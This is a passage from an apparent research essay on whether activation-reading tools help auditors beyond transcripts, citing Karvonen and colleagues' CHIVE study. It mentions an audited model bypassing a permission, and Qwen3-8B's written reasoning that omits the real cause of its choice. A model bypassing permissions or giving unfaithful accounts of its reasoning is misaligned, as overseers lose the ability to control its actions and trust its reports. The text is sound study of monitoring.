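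A claim about a hidden state can also contain a claim about causes. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an audit that found a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive until someone has tested them by intervening. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript.

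Another defense of interpretability tools is that they suggest hypotheses for auditors to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four explanations from the original work on natural language autoencoders, including the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.5, which predates that work, and asked for its best guesses at the explanation. Its first three guesses included the published explanation in 6 of 10 attempts for the Russian replies and in every attempt for the other three behaviors. However, an auditor with three guesses still has to find out which one is right, and the early mentions of Russian in the activations were evidence about which one was.

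#### Missing or false reasoning

There is strong evidence that transcripts can misstate a model's reasoning, some of it from CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues turned on written reasoning in Qwen3-8B and asked it to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it cited the show's popularity but did not mention its position. When they moved the show to the bottom of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

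The researchers discovered this by editing the prompt, without reading activations. When they repeated the prediction test on Qwen responses that included written reasoning, the tools again did not improve predictions, even on claims where the transcript-only predictor had been unsure. So it is well established that transcripts leave gaps, but not that current activation tools can fill those gaps for ordinary models.

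### A comparison that could settle the matter

Researchers could adapt the test that measures how much an interpreter gains from the prompt. They would ask readers about a hidden state, giving some the text, some the activations, and some both. The text must not reveal the answer, and the researchers need another way to establish what the answer is. They could ask whether an instruction caused an action, then check by rerunning the model without the instruction, as in the hint experiment. Or they could pass identical text through models with different hidden motives and ask which motive each model has. Readers with only the text could do no better than chance, so this test could show that activations reveal a motive, but not how often activations would help in an ordinary audit.

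All the readers should be copies of one strong model and learn from the same labeled examples, so that none has the advantage the probe had in the hint experiment. The control reader should now receive the text with activations from the wrong run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes a similar control, which compares monitors trained on a model's original activations with monitors trained on other states of the same model.

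| Result | What it would mean for that question |
|---|---|
| Both together do no better than the text | The activations add nothing that the reader can use |
| Both together beat the text, and activations alone do equally well | The interpreter doesn't need the text |
| Both together beat either one alone | The interpreter needs the activations and the text |

CHIVE found that predictors given the text and an activation tool did no better than predictors given only the text. It did not test predictors given only activations, and its predictors were not trained to use the tools' outputs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the tools themselves on CHIVE's data. The case for relying on the transcript would be much stronger if trained tools still added nothing on new behaviors while text-only predictors with the same training kept improving.
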